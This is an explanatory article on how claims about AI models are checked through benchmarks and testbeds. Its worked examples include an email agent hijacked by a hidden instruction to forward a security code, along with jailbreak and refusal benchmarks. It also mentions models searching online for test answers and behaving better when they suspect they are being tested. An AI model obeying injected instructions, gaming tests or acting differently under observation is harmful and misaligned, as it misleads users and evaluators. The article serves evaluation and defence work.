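# Testbeds and Benchmarks: How Claims About AI Models Are Checked

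## What is claimed about a model, and two ways to check it

Evaluators can check claims about AI models with benchmarks and testbeds. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, so evaluators can compare models by their scores. A testbed is a controlled environment in which evaluators can change the models, attacks, defences and conditions and record the effects. Regulators have begun to rely on such results. For example, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) notes that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

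A claim is a statement that a named model or system has a property, to a stated degree, under stated conditions. The property can be almost anything. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists accuracy, explainability, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety, security and the mitigation of harmful bias, and says each needs its own set of measurements. A model's accuracy score is therefore poor evidence about its security.

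### The parts of a claim

One claim that might be made about a model is "this email agent resists hijacking". An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, in this case for reading, searching and sending email. Agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, means getting the agent to follow instructions hidden in data it reads. For example, an outsider sends the user an ordinary-looking message containing a line that tells the agent to forward the latest security code to another address. When the user later asks for a summary of the inbox, the agent reads the line and may obey it. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute this weakness to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data.

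Nobody can test the claim as it stands, because it doesn't specify the system, attacker, harm, rate or period.

"Email agent" might mean the language model alone or the deployed system, which includes the model's instructions, tools, filters, users and monitoring. Test results for the two can differ widely. Using 2024 models, Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and in 8% with existing defences such as a separate attack detector. Testing an agent with its detector therefore doesn't show how often attacks would succeed without it.

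The choice of which harm to test matters about as much. The attacker goals in that study ranged from sending a generic email to giving away a two-factor authentication code, and attacks rarely succeeded when the goal was unusually sensitive. Testing only the theft of security codes would therefore have made the agent look more resistant than testing only unwanted emails.

"Resists" could mean that the agent never obeys a hidden instruction, obeys less often than a rival product, or obeys in under 1% of attempts. Even a precise rate per attempt is incomplete without a period, because a user who keeps the agent running for a year cares about the risk over the whole year. Suppose that 1% of malicious emails succeed and that each is an independent try. Over 100 emails, the probability of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. This is only a rough guide because real attempts are not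 independent. Near-identical emails will tend to fail together, and an attacker who learns from failures will do better.

A testable version, with invented details, might be that version 3 of the agent, with its present instructions, tools and spam filter, sends a security code to an outsider in fewer than 1% of attacked tasks. The claim would apply to an attacker who can place one email in the inbox, knows which tools the agent has, cannot inspect the model and may try ten wordings per task. It would lapse after six months, or sooner if the developer changes the model or the filter. A tester would know how to check this claim. In NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework (the letters stand for test, evaluation, verification and validation), the question also comes before the test. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) says that under the framework an organisation builds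 an assessment from its own objectives instead of using a one-size-fits-all test.

### Describing the attacker

Most of the detail in the testable version describes the attacker. Security researchers call this description a threat model, and it covers the attacker's goal, knowledge, access, budget and number of attempts. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, provides the standard vocabulary.

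For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, the taxonomy has three families of attack:

- **Evasion** attacks alter the input to a finished model so that it gives the wrong answer. Altered stop signs that a vision system reads as speed limit signs are the well-known case. A common measure of resistance is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still labels correctly under every permitted change to the input.
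- **Poisoning** attacks tamper with the training data, or with the model itself, so that the model learns something false or carries a hidden trigger.
- **Privacy** attacks extract information about the training data or the model, for example whether a particular person's record was in the training set.

For generative AI, which includes language models, Vassilev and colleagues list poisoning, direct prompting and indirect prompt injection. In direct prompting, the attacker talks to the model. In indirect prompt injection, as in the email agent's case, the attacker plants text where the model will find it. Many products combine predictive and generative AI, though. If the agent sits behind a spam filter, an attacker who rewords the message to get past the filter uses one email for both an evasion attack on the filter and an injection attack on the agent.

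The taxonomy also sorts attacks by what they damage. Hidden text that stops the agent from summarising the inbox harms availability. Text that makes it send a phishing link to a colleague harms integrity, and text that makes it hand over a security code harms privacy. An agent may resist one of these kinds of attack well and another badly.

Attackers also differ in how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to send queries, while grey-box attackers fall in between. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge of a commercial product, but evaluators assume it to test the system against the worst case. Attacks can also be static or adaptive. The evaluator fixes a static attack before the test without regard to the model or defence,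 while an adaptive attack is designed or revised against that particular model or defence.

Once the threat model is settled, the evaluator can measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker reaches the goal. The choice of denominator matters. Suppose a tester tries five hidden messages on each of 100 email tasks, and 20 of the 500 attempts succeed, each on a different task. The rate is 4% per attempt and 20% per task. Debenedetti and colleagues count by "security case", a pairing of one user task with one attacker goal. When they run several attacks, they sometimes count a case as a successful attack if any of them works, reasoning that an adaptive attacker would use the best one for each case. They also report the share of user tasks that the agent completes, because an agent that never opened an email would have an attack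 success rate of zero.

### Benchmark or testbed

An evaluator could check the email agent with a benchmark by giving the same 500 emails with hidden instructions to every agent on the market and counting how often each one obeys. In a benchmark, the items and the scoring stay fixed and only the agent changes, so the scores are comparable. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) defines benchmarks in much the same way.

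Alternatively, the evaluator could build a simulated mailbox and run a series of experiments in it. They could test the agent with and without its filter, put the same attack in an email body and then in an attachment, and rewrite an attack after looking at the filter. In a testbed like this, the evaluator chooses what to hold fixed in each experiment. If only the filter changes between two runs, a difference in the results larger than chance variation is due to the filter.

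Testbeds are older than language models. *Introducing The Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) described a simulated robot in an unpredictable simulated world, both with adjustable parameters, which let the researchers try different reasoning strategies in different environments. *Benchmarks, Test Beds, Controlled Experimentation, and the Design of Agent Architectures* (Hanks, Pollack and Cohen, 1993) discussed both benchmarks and testbeds. Hanks criticized two experiments with Tileworld agents, arguing that their planning method was feasible only because the testbed was so simple, with at most four primitive actions open to the agent. The same objection could be made to any simulated mailbox.

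One modern reason to build testbeds is that there are so many combinations of attacks, defences, model architectures and datasets to test. The documentation for Dioptra, a NIST test platform that lets researchers plug in different datasets, models and evaluations, calls this a "combinatorial explosion". Ten attacks, ten defences, five models and four datasets make 2,000 combinations, and a defence that works in one may fail in another.

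| | Benchmark | Testbed |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Compare models on one score | Learn which conditions make an attack or a defence work |
| Inputs | The same items for every model | Chosen or generated for each experiment |
| Attacker | Usually static, written into the items | Static or adaptive |
| Output | A score, often with a rank | A set of results, one for each combination of conditions |
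| Comparability | High, if everyone runs the test in the same way | Limited to runs that share a configuration |
| Cost | Low for each further model | Higher, since each experiment needs design and skilled staff |

The entry on cost explains much of why benchmarks are popular. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, published with a draft guide in January 2026, recommends them particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but says they cannot meet every evaluation objective. The entry on attackers has exceptions. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that some benchmarks for other security risks use attacks that optimise against the defence being tested.

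Red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers to find failures, fits neither category well. It mainly produces a list of weaknesses, and it can be done in a testbed or on a live product. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI institutes, excludes red teaming from its guidance on automated evaluations, even the parts that a program can carry out.

People use "testbed" and "benchmark" loosely. NIST (2026) calls its new Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme a "sequestered testbed environment", but it is a benchmark by the definitions above, because it scores models on blind data with common metrics and publishes a leaderboard. Press reports of the launch used both words in their titles, as in Bennet's *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance* (2026) and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance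 on Blind Test Data*.

AgentDojo can be used as a benchmark or a testbed. The AgentDojo paper describes it as an extensible environment and "not a static test suite", though it also calls it a "benchmark environment". *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also contrasts it with static benchmarks. But *StepGuard* (2026), a paper about a guard model that vets an agent's tool calls, uses AgentDojo as one of several test suites and reports attack success rate and task completion. An evaluator who runs AgentDojo's tasks, attacks and scoring unchanged is using it as a benchmark, while one who writes a new attack against a particular guard and runs everything again is using it as a testbed. A reader of a test report is therefore better off checking what the evaluator held fixed than relying on the software's label.

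### From a score to a claim

Both methods produce numbers, and someone must still decide what claims the numbers support. Ghosh (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, treats this step as part of building an evaluation. Salaudeen and colleagues offer a procedure for it, borrowed largely from psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing.

They begin by separating things that AI developers tend to run together. For the email agent, the set of attacked email tasks is the *instrument*. "Six of 300 attacks succeeded" is a *measurement*. Reading that 2% as a sign of resistance to malicious email is an *evaluation*, and "this email agent resists hijacking" is the *claim*. The procedure then has three steps:

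1. Decide whether the claim is about a criterion, which a tester can measure directly (the success rate on a given kind of email), or a construct, which is abstract and needs indirect evidence ("resistance to hijacking", "trustworthiness").
2. State the claim, and compare its subject with the property that the tester actually measured.
3. Examine whether the evidence supports the claim directly or only by way of some intermediate construct.

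A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. Their main worked example is GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They find that GPQA gives fair support to a claim about accuracy on questions of that type. A claim about answering scientific questions in general has weaker support, because nobody had checked whether GPQA scores predict later performance on other specialised tests. A claim about general reasoning has even less support, since a high score might reflect memorised knowledge.

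The email agent's 2% can be used to support broader claims in the same way. Suppose first that the developer claims only that the agent would score about 2% on similar emails. This claim still depends on whether the test includes the relevant kinds of cases (content validity) and whether the result holds for other inputs, settings and times, including real use (external validity). External validity suffers if the test inbox is much tidier than real ones, or if the model recognizes or suspects that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behaves better as a result.

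Suppose the developer claims that the agent will also withstand instructions hidden in calendar invitations. The tester tested only email, so the claim needs criterion validity, or evidence that email scores predict calendar scores. Running both tests on a dozen agents would provide some initial evidence.

The unqualified claim "this agent resists hijacking" is about a construct, so its test needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes this requirement as measuring the phenomenon and only the phenomenon. For Salaudeen and colleagues, a valid test should reflect the internal structure of the property, agree with other tests of the same property, and stay distinct from tests of different ones. Security tests easily fail on distinctness. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended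 to be easier to attack, and suggested that weak models had low attack success rates because they often failed at the attacker's task even after the injection had worked, so the rates partly measured incompetence. Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, also weakens construct validity, because the score then partly measures memory.

The last kind, consequential validity, concerns what happens when people act on the result, for instance when a firm stops having people review outgoing mail because a model scored well.

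Psychometricians disagree about whether all these kinds of validity are aspects of construct validity. Salaudeen and colleagues side with those who keep them apart, arguing that a test that reliably predicts an outcome can be useful even while its construct is in dispute. This seems right for a firm choosing an email agent. If a test predicts which agents attackers will hijack, the firm can act on it before anyone has settled what "resistance" is. Salaudeen and colleagues also quote a point from the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl that everyone in the debate can accept: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

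The procedure leaves a good deal to judgement. The paper describes its own validity ratings as subjective and acknowledges that AI research has no agreed map of how constructs such as reasoning relate to one another and to measurable scores. Security claims pose a further difficulty because of the procedure's origins. An attacker looks for the inputs that make an agent fail, whereas nobody in an ordinary examination looks for the one question that a particular candidate cannot answer. If an agent fails on 2% of the test emails, an attacker who works out which 2% will send only those.

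## How a benchmark turns a claim into a score

An evaluator turns a claim into a benchmark score by choosing a property to measure, collecting test items, fixing the prompt and settings, running the model, applying a scoring rule and aggregating the results. Any of these steps can make the score a less accurate measure of the property.

*Measuring what Matters*, a November 2025 review of language-model benchmarks, provides the most systematic evidence of how often this happens. The reviewers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI language model, left 522. A team of 29 experts then read those papers, kept 445, and answered the same questions about the definitions, tasks, scoring and claims in each. Nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one of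 these areas.

The review misses benchmarks that companies publish without peer review. Its percentages are also approximate because coding the papers required judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The six steps

About 78% of the papers defined the property they meant to measure, but nearly half of those properties were contested, such as harmlessness, so two harmlessness benchmarks can rank the same models differently even if neither contains an error. The properties were also composites in 61% of cases. A "safety" score that averages politeness with how often a model refuses dangerous requests will rise when the model becomes more polite, even if it refuses no more of them.

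A benchmark's items are a sample of those the evaluator could have used, and often they are the ones that were easy to get. At least 27% of the reviewed papers relied at least partly on such convenience sampling. The reviewers give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on AIME wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

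The prompt and settings also affect the score. According to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, the July 2026 guide from NAAIMES, an evaluator learns little about what a model can do from a prompt that suits it badly. Evaluators may therefore vary the prompt between models to get each model's best performance, but they should score every model the same way. They should also tune prompts on separate items, because tuning on the reported items inflates the score. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests reserving 20–30% of the items for the final run.

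When an evaluator runs a model, its performance can depend on the provider, for instance because one provider serves a compressed version under the same name. The model's answers also vary between runs, even with the randomness setting (the "temperature") set to zero. Some models exploit loopholes in the test, for example by searching for the answers online.

Of the benchmarks, 81% scored answers at least partly by exact matching, in which a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. This works for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but it works badly for longer answers, because there are many ways to word a correct answer and the program accepts only one. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a specific output format, which a model may get wrong even when it has the right answer.

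The way attempts are combined into a score changes what the score means. Suppose a model solves each item half of the time. Its average over single attempts is 50%. If the evaluator allows five independent attempts and counts an item as solved when any of them works, the score is 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97%. The 50% is the relevant score for a user who will ask only once, while the 97% is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* is meant to help with this weakness.

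Only 53% of the papers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers use GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, as a worked example. They judge it a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but are more doubtful that its scores show logical reasoning.

### Robust accuracy of image classifiers

Unlike harmlessness, the robustness of an image classifier has an exact mathematical definition. Benchmarks still can't measure it exactly.

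An image classifier assigns a label, such as "cat" or "truck", to a picture. An attacker can often make it choose the wrong label by changing the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. To define robustness, researchers set a limit, ε, on the change to each pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may move each one up or down by at most 8. Robust accuracy is then

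RA(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

Here n is the number of test images, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, f is the classifier and δ is the attacker's change. The condition ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε means that no value in the image changes by more than ε. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier gives the correct label and 0 if it doesn't. Because of the minimum, an image counts toward the score only if the classifier labels it correctly under every permitted change.

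Evaluators cannot check every possible change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Each value can shift by any whole number from −8 to +8, so a single image has up to 17^3072 versions, a number with about 3,780 digits. Evaluators instead run attacks, which are programs that search for a harmful change, and count the images on which every attack fails.

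This count gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. An image is certainly not robust if an attack finds a change that fools the classifier, but when every attack fails, the attacks may have missed such a change. In the formula, the attacks take the minimum over the few changes they try, which can't be lower than the minimum over all of them.

Suppose a classifier labels 9,300 of 10,000 images correctly, one attack makes it misclassify 2,000 of these, and a second attack makes it misclassify another 300. The measured robust accuracy is 70%. A third attack might lower it to 65%, but no further attack could raise it. The evaluator therefore knows only that the true figure is between 0 and 70%.

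A lower bound requires a proof that no permitted change works. Methods for proving this exist, but they can have errors. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, mentions a benchmark that revealed bugs in three established verification programs.

The score also depends on which images are in the denominator. The *Evaluation Metrics* page for HEART, a library for these tests, defines robust accuracy over all images and "adversarial accuracy" over only those the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. In the example above, the same 7,000 images still labelled correctly after the attack give a robust accuracy of 70% and an adversarial accuracy of 75%.

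### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers testing their own defences could easily overestimate them by using attacks that were too weak. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein responded with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no parameters for the tester to tune.

Two of the attacks use the classifier's gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would affect the classifier's error. They take a step that increases the error, pull back any pixel that exceeds the limit, and repeat. Another attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label. Square Attack tries random square patches without using gradients and keeps those that help fool the classifier. It is useful against gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the classifier about as easy to fool.

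Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to retest more than 50 defended models. According to Talluri, they measured lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than ten percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard that also dates from 2020, made AutoAttack its standard test. It lists each model's accuracy with and without the attack, its architecture and whether its developers trained it on extra data. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four of its attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) applies the same rule to a different set of attacks. Averaging accuracy across the attacks would overstate robustness. If a classifier is perfect on unaltered images and two attacks each cause errors on a different 20% of them, its average accuracy under attack is 80%, but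 it classifies only 60% of the images correctly under both.

Researchers were still using the leaderboard in mid-2026, but it appears to have gained few recent models. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 models in the main CIFAR-10 category, none of them published after 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists a model by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. The group reported in 2024 that its best model had an AutoAttack accuracy of about 74%, at a time when the best ordinary classifiers got nearly all unaltered CIFAR-10 images right.

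They also argued that robust accuracy would level off at around 90%, for people as well as for models, because some permitted changes produce a picture that no longer fits its original label. A classifier that gives a reasonable answer for such a picture is marked wrong. So even an exact definition of robustness can differ slightly from what people mean by the word.

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* changed the standard test slightly, leaving out FAB and using a quarter of the test images. Its figures were about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's, a small difference that could still change the order of two closely ranked models.

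Another limit of AutoAttack is that it is a fixed suite, and a suite chosen in advance often fails against a new kind of defence. Talluri cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. A high score also covers only one kind of change. In another benchmark, MultiRobustBench, researchers tested 16 models against nine types of attack at 20 strengths and found that accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing. A developer who says that a classifier "is robust" should therefore state the type of change and the value of ε.

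### Refusal benchmarks and their judges

Developers of language models often claim that a model refuses dangerous requests even when an attacker tries to get around its training. AdvBench and HarmBench are two well-known benchmarks that test this. No formula defines a success, so the score depends heavily on who or what judges the answers.

Zou and colleagues released AdvBench in 2023 together with an attack called GCG, which adds odd-looking text to a request and optimises that text until the model complies. Researchers mostly use AdvBench for its list of about 500 items, each a harmful instruction, such as to write malware or explain how to build a bomb. They often score a response by searching it for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and count it as a success for the attacker if it contains none.

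This rule wrongly counts a model that rambles or changes the subject as having complied, and a model that apologises and then gives the instructions as having refused.

HarmBench, which Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024, has 510 items, including some that come with images or a background document. For most items, a language model trained as a judge reads the request and the response and decides whether the response does what the request asked. For items about copyrighted text, a program checks for overlap with the original. HarmBench also fixes the length of the responses, because a longer response gives the model more room to do something harmful and earlier papers had used different lengths. The original study covered 18 attack methods and 33 models, so its main result is a table of attack success rates instead of one score.

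A stricter judge can produce a much lower attack success rate from the same responses. Suppose an attacker sends a model 200 harmful requests and 120 of the responses contain no refusal phrase. A phrase-matching judge counts all 120 as successes, a rate of 60%. A judge that reads the responses finds that 50 of the 120 are nonsense or off the subject, which leaves 70 successes, or 35%. An expert who counts only accurate and usable instructions finds 30, or 15%.

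In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), Souly and colleagues found that earlier automated scoring methods rated attacks as substantially more effective than human graders did. Many of the attacks counted as successful had produced answers of little use to anyone.

A stricter judge usually makes the attack look weaker and the model look safer, so researchers with a new attack to publish have a reason to prefer a lenient judge, while developers have a reason to prefer a strict one. The right standard depends on the claim. If the developer claims that the model never starts to comply, a useless attempt at bomb-making instructions is still a failure. The expert's standard is better for testing a claim that the model gives no practical help to criminals.

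A judge's errors matter most when the true rate is low. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the harmless answers. The measured rate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5.9%, and roughly 85% of the flagged answers are harmless. NAAIMES recommends comparing an automated judge with human judgements on a representative sample, which would reveal this problem if the sample were large enough.

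A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score, just like the email agent that never opens an email, so an evaluator also needs to test the model on harmless requests.

### Contamination and withheld data

AdvBench's instructions are public, so a developer can train a model to refuse exactly those. The model would then get an excellent score but might still comply when the same requests are reworded. This is called contamination, and it can happen unintentionally because developers train language models on huge amounts of text from the web, where benchmark questions and discussions of the answers circulate.

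*Measuring what Matters* cites some evidence of this effect in maths problems. In one study, models scored significantly lower on new questions similar to those in GSM8K, which the reviewers take as a likely sign of contamination. Reuse makes the problem worse because models may have already seen the reused items. Around four in ten of the benchmarks in the review took items from earlier benchmarks.

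The reviewers also describe a slower process that affects even models that have never seen the test items. When many teams try to improve on the same benchmark, they keep the techniques that raise scores on it and drop the others. After a few years, the techniques they have kept suit that benchmark and may not work as well elsewhere.

Evaluators can partly address the problem of benchmark items appearing in training data. They can put a unique string of characters, called a canary, in the benchmark files, so that developers can filter the files out of their training data and others can test whether a model has learned the string. Evaluators can also generate new items with a program or keep some items private.

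NIST's AITE programme keeps all of its test data private. Outside organisations supply the datasets, and developers submit the models. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), the programme started in July 2026 with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to have hundreds of tests eventually. The same document describes one test with 641 trials on controlling quantum dots (tiny semiconductor devices), one with 10,000 on variants in the human genome, and one with 3,000 on recognising public safety events in images. The tests measure ability at these tasks, and NIST doesn't describe an attacker in any of them.

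Withholding the data works well against memorisation if the data had not been published before. It works less well against the gradual process described above, because a developer who submits many versions of a model could still learn from the scores which changes help. NIST publishes the results for every submitted system with the name of the organisation, so outsiders could at least notice repeated submissions.

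According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the agency protects the test data as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't secret enough to classify. Outside researchers can read the test plans, the metrics and the published measures of uncertainty. But they can't examine the data for wrong labels, check whether the items represent the task, or rerun the test, so they have to trust NIST and the organisation that supplied the data.

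This trade seems reasonable for comparing models, but less so for a safety claim that the public has to rely on. Publishing a sample of the items and withholding the rest would allow some scrutiny, but only if the sample were representative. NIST warns against taking the scores as a sign of similar performance on new data and tasks.

### Guidance for evaluators

NIST has also tried to improve how other organisations run benchmarks. *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), a draft from January 2026, is described in NIST's announcement as voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, use or test AI systems. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

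The draft sets out three principles for designing a test: results should be comparable between models, test conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and the evaluator should control costs. These principles can conflict. Giving the email agent a realistic inbox for each customer would make the test more like real use, but it would cost more and make scores harder to compare. Executive Gov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* reports that the draft also covers internet access during tests, uncertainty in the results and the need to qualify claims. These are sensible demands, given how few papers in the 445-benchmark review reported uncertainty.

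Comments on the draft closed on March 31, 2026, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a final version since. The NAAIMES guide still linked to the draft in July. A list of news from NIST's AI centre in early December included no final version, but this is weak evidence because the list also leaves out the January draft.

The NAAIMES guide builds on NIST's draft and is meant for third-party evaluators who use existing tests. It is the network's first guide to best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Much of it covers practical steps such as keeping full logs, recording the exact model version, and noting whether the model's safeguards were on. Noting the safeguards is vital for a refusal benchmark because the same model could score very differently with and without its filters.

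Because the guide excludes red teaming, an evaluator running HarmBench can use the guide's advice on judges and logs, but it doesn't cover how to choose attacks, how many attempts to allow, or how to tell when an attack was too weak. Those choices can change a result by ten percentage points or more, as the history of AutoAttack shows.

### The case for benchmarks

AutoAttack's history is also the best argument for benchmarks. Before 2020, researchers mostly tested their defences with attacks they had chosen and tuned themselves, so readers couldn't tell whether a high score came from a good defence or a weak attack. Once Croce and Hein ran the same attacks on everyone's models, it became obvious which claims were inflated. AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robustness, but it gives the same kind of bound for every model, and a low score is conclusive evidence that a model isn't robust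 to the attacks tested. In June 2026, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* still described it as widely considered the most reliable benchmark of its kind.

Benchmarks are also useful for screening because each additional model costs little to test. An organisation choosing between ten email agents can run all ten through a benchmark, drop the ones that follow obvious hidden instructions, and spend its budget for skilled testers on the two or three that remain.

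Finally, anyone with the items and the settings can repeat a benchmark. Outsiders can check a developer's published score on a public benchmark, and the developer can rerun the benchmark after every change. If an update to the email agent's instructions raises the attack success rate on the same 500 emails from 2% to 9%, the developer has good reason to hold the update back, even if neither figure is an accurate estimate of the risk to a real user.

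## How a testbed is built and run

A benchmark can show that an update has made the email agent easier to attack, but not why. The developer may have changed the model, its instructions and the spam filter at once. In a testbed, an evaluator can change these separately and in combination to find the cause.

### The parts of a testbed

Most testbeds have six parts, though designers name and divide them differently. For the email agent they would be:

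| Part | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| System under test (the agent) | The user's request and the results of tool calls | Further tool calls and a final answer |
| Simulated environment (the mailbox) | A starting set of emails, then the agent's tool calls | Search results, opened emails, a changed mailbox |
| Attack module | The attacker's goal and whatever the threat model lets the attacker know | A malicious email |
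| Defence module | The emails the agent is about to read, or the actions it is about to take | The same material, cleaned, flagged or blocked |
| Measurement module | The mailbox before and after, and the agent's answer | Whether the user's task succeeded, and whether the attack did |
| Record | Versions, settings and logs | Enough information to repeat the run |

In a single run, the attack module places its email in the inbox and the agent receives the user's request. Each time the agent calls a tool, the mailbox returns a result, which passes through the defence before the agent reads it. When the agent stops, the measurement module checks what has changed. For an image classifier, the environment can be a folder of labelled pictures, and the attack module alters pixels instead of planting text.

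The parts of a testbed need fixed interfaces. If every attack produces a piece of text and every defence accepts one, the evaluator can replace an attack or a defence without rewriting the rest.

### Armory and Dioptra

Two US government agencies built early testbeds of this kind, both at first for attacks on predictive AI. DARPA, the military's research agency, launched a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). One of the programme's three main objectives was a new testbed for measuring defences against specific threat scenarios (DARPA, 2019).

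The result was Armory. An evaluator describes a test in a configuration file, and Armory runs it in a container, a software package that behaves the same way on different machines. Its scenarios specify the attacker's circumstances. In the speech recognition scenario in Armory's documentation, the attacker alters recordings in advance, not live. The sound travels over a single perfect channel under some threat models, while others may add a second channel with echoes. The main measures include the share of words the system gets wrong, and the baseline defence is MP3 compression.

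According to DARPA (2021), researchers often believed that a defence would work against a range of attacks, then found that it failed when the attacks were changed slightly. Google Research therefore contributed "test dummies", defences already known to be broken, so that evaluators could practise finding the faults. The dummies could also be used to check a testbed. If its attacks can't defeat a defence known to be broken, its good results for other defences are little evidence that those defences work. Two Six Labs now reserves the original Armory for GARD's participants and offers everyone else a more flexible successor, armory-library.

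NIST developed Dioptra in response to a similar problem. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (2021), by Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, already describes its parts as interchangeable. NIST's *Motivation* page still uses an image classifier as its example. An attacker may alter pixels, or print a colourful patch and place it in front of the camera. A defender may change how the classifier is trained or clean up each picture before classifying it.

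To test how well such a cleaning step protects a traffic-sign classifier, an evaluator using Dioptra would write a Python function for each stage: loading the pictures, training the classifier, attacking the pictures, cleaning them and measuring accuracy. They would then chain these functions in an "entrypoint", which also lists the settings to choose for each run. NIST's *Entrypoints* page compares these settings to knobs. A "job" is one run with particular settings, such as a pixel limit of 8/255 with the cleaning step turned on.

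Before a job starts, Dioptra checks that the functions fit together, for example that none of them will receive text when it needs a table. This check can't detect a scoring rule that measures the wrong thing.

A job can save its output to disk as an "artifact" for later jobs to load. The evaluator can therefore train the classifier once and run every attack on it. If they retrained it for each attack, they couldn't tell whether a difference in accuracy came from the attack or from the training.

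Dioptra also automatically takes a snapshot of each component's version and stores the history and inputs of every experiment, so another evaluator can repeat it later. But a snapshot can't preserve a model that runs on a company's servers, because the company may change or withdraw it.

Dioptra was in pre-release until July 26, 2024, according to SC Media's *NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*. The current release in May 2026 was 1.1.0. NIST's *Dioptra* package page lists developers, buyers and auditors among its intended users. Dioptra can run any Python code, but it mainly organises experiments, so an evaluator who wants a simulated mailbox has to write or import one.

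### What a grid of runs reveals

A testbed with interchangeable parts lets the evaluator run a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of those parts. Suppose there are 4 models, 5 attacks, 3 defences (counting "no defence" as one) and 2 datasets. That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. Models' answers vary between runs, so the evaluator runs each combination three times, for 360 runs. With 100 tasks in each run, that comes to 36,000 task attempts.

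With invented results, the attack success rates might be:

| Defence | Short emails | Long reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Attack detector | 4% | 36% | 20% |
| Repeating the user's request | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Each figure for a single dataset averages 60 runs (4 models × 5 attacks × 3 repeats). The two defences have the same overall average, but the detector is much better on short emails and almost useless on long reports. The effect of the defence depends on the dataset, which statisticians call an interaction. The detector is the better choice for a shop that answers short customer emails, but not for a law firm that reads long contracts.

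Even the detector's 4% attack success rate is an average over five attacks, so four of them might never succeed while the fifth succeeds 20% of the time.

The evaluator can instead start from one combination and change one thing at a time. This takes only 11 combinations: the starting one, plus three other models, four other attacks, two other defences and one other dataset. But if the starting combination uses short emails and no defence, the evaluator never tries the detector on long reports and so misses its weakness. In the full grid, some of the 120 results will look odd by chance, so the evaluator should repeat a surprising one before relying on it.

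### AgentDojo

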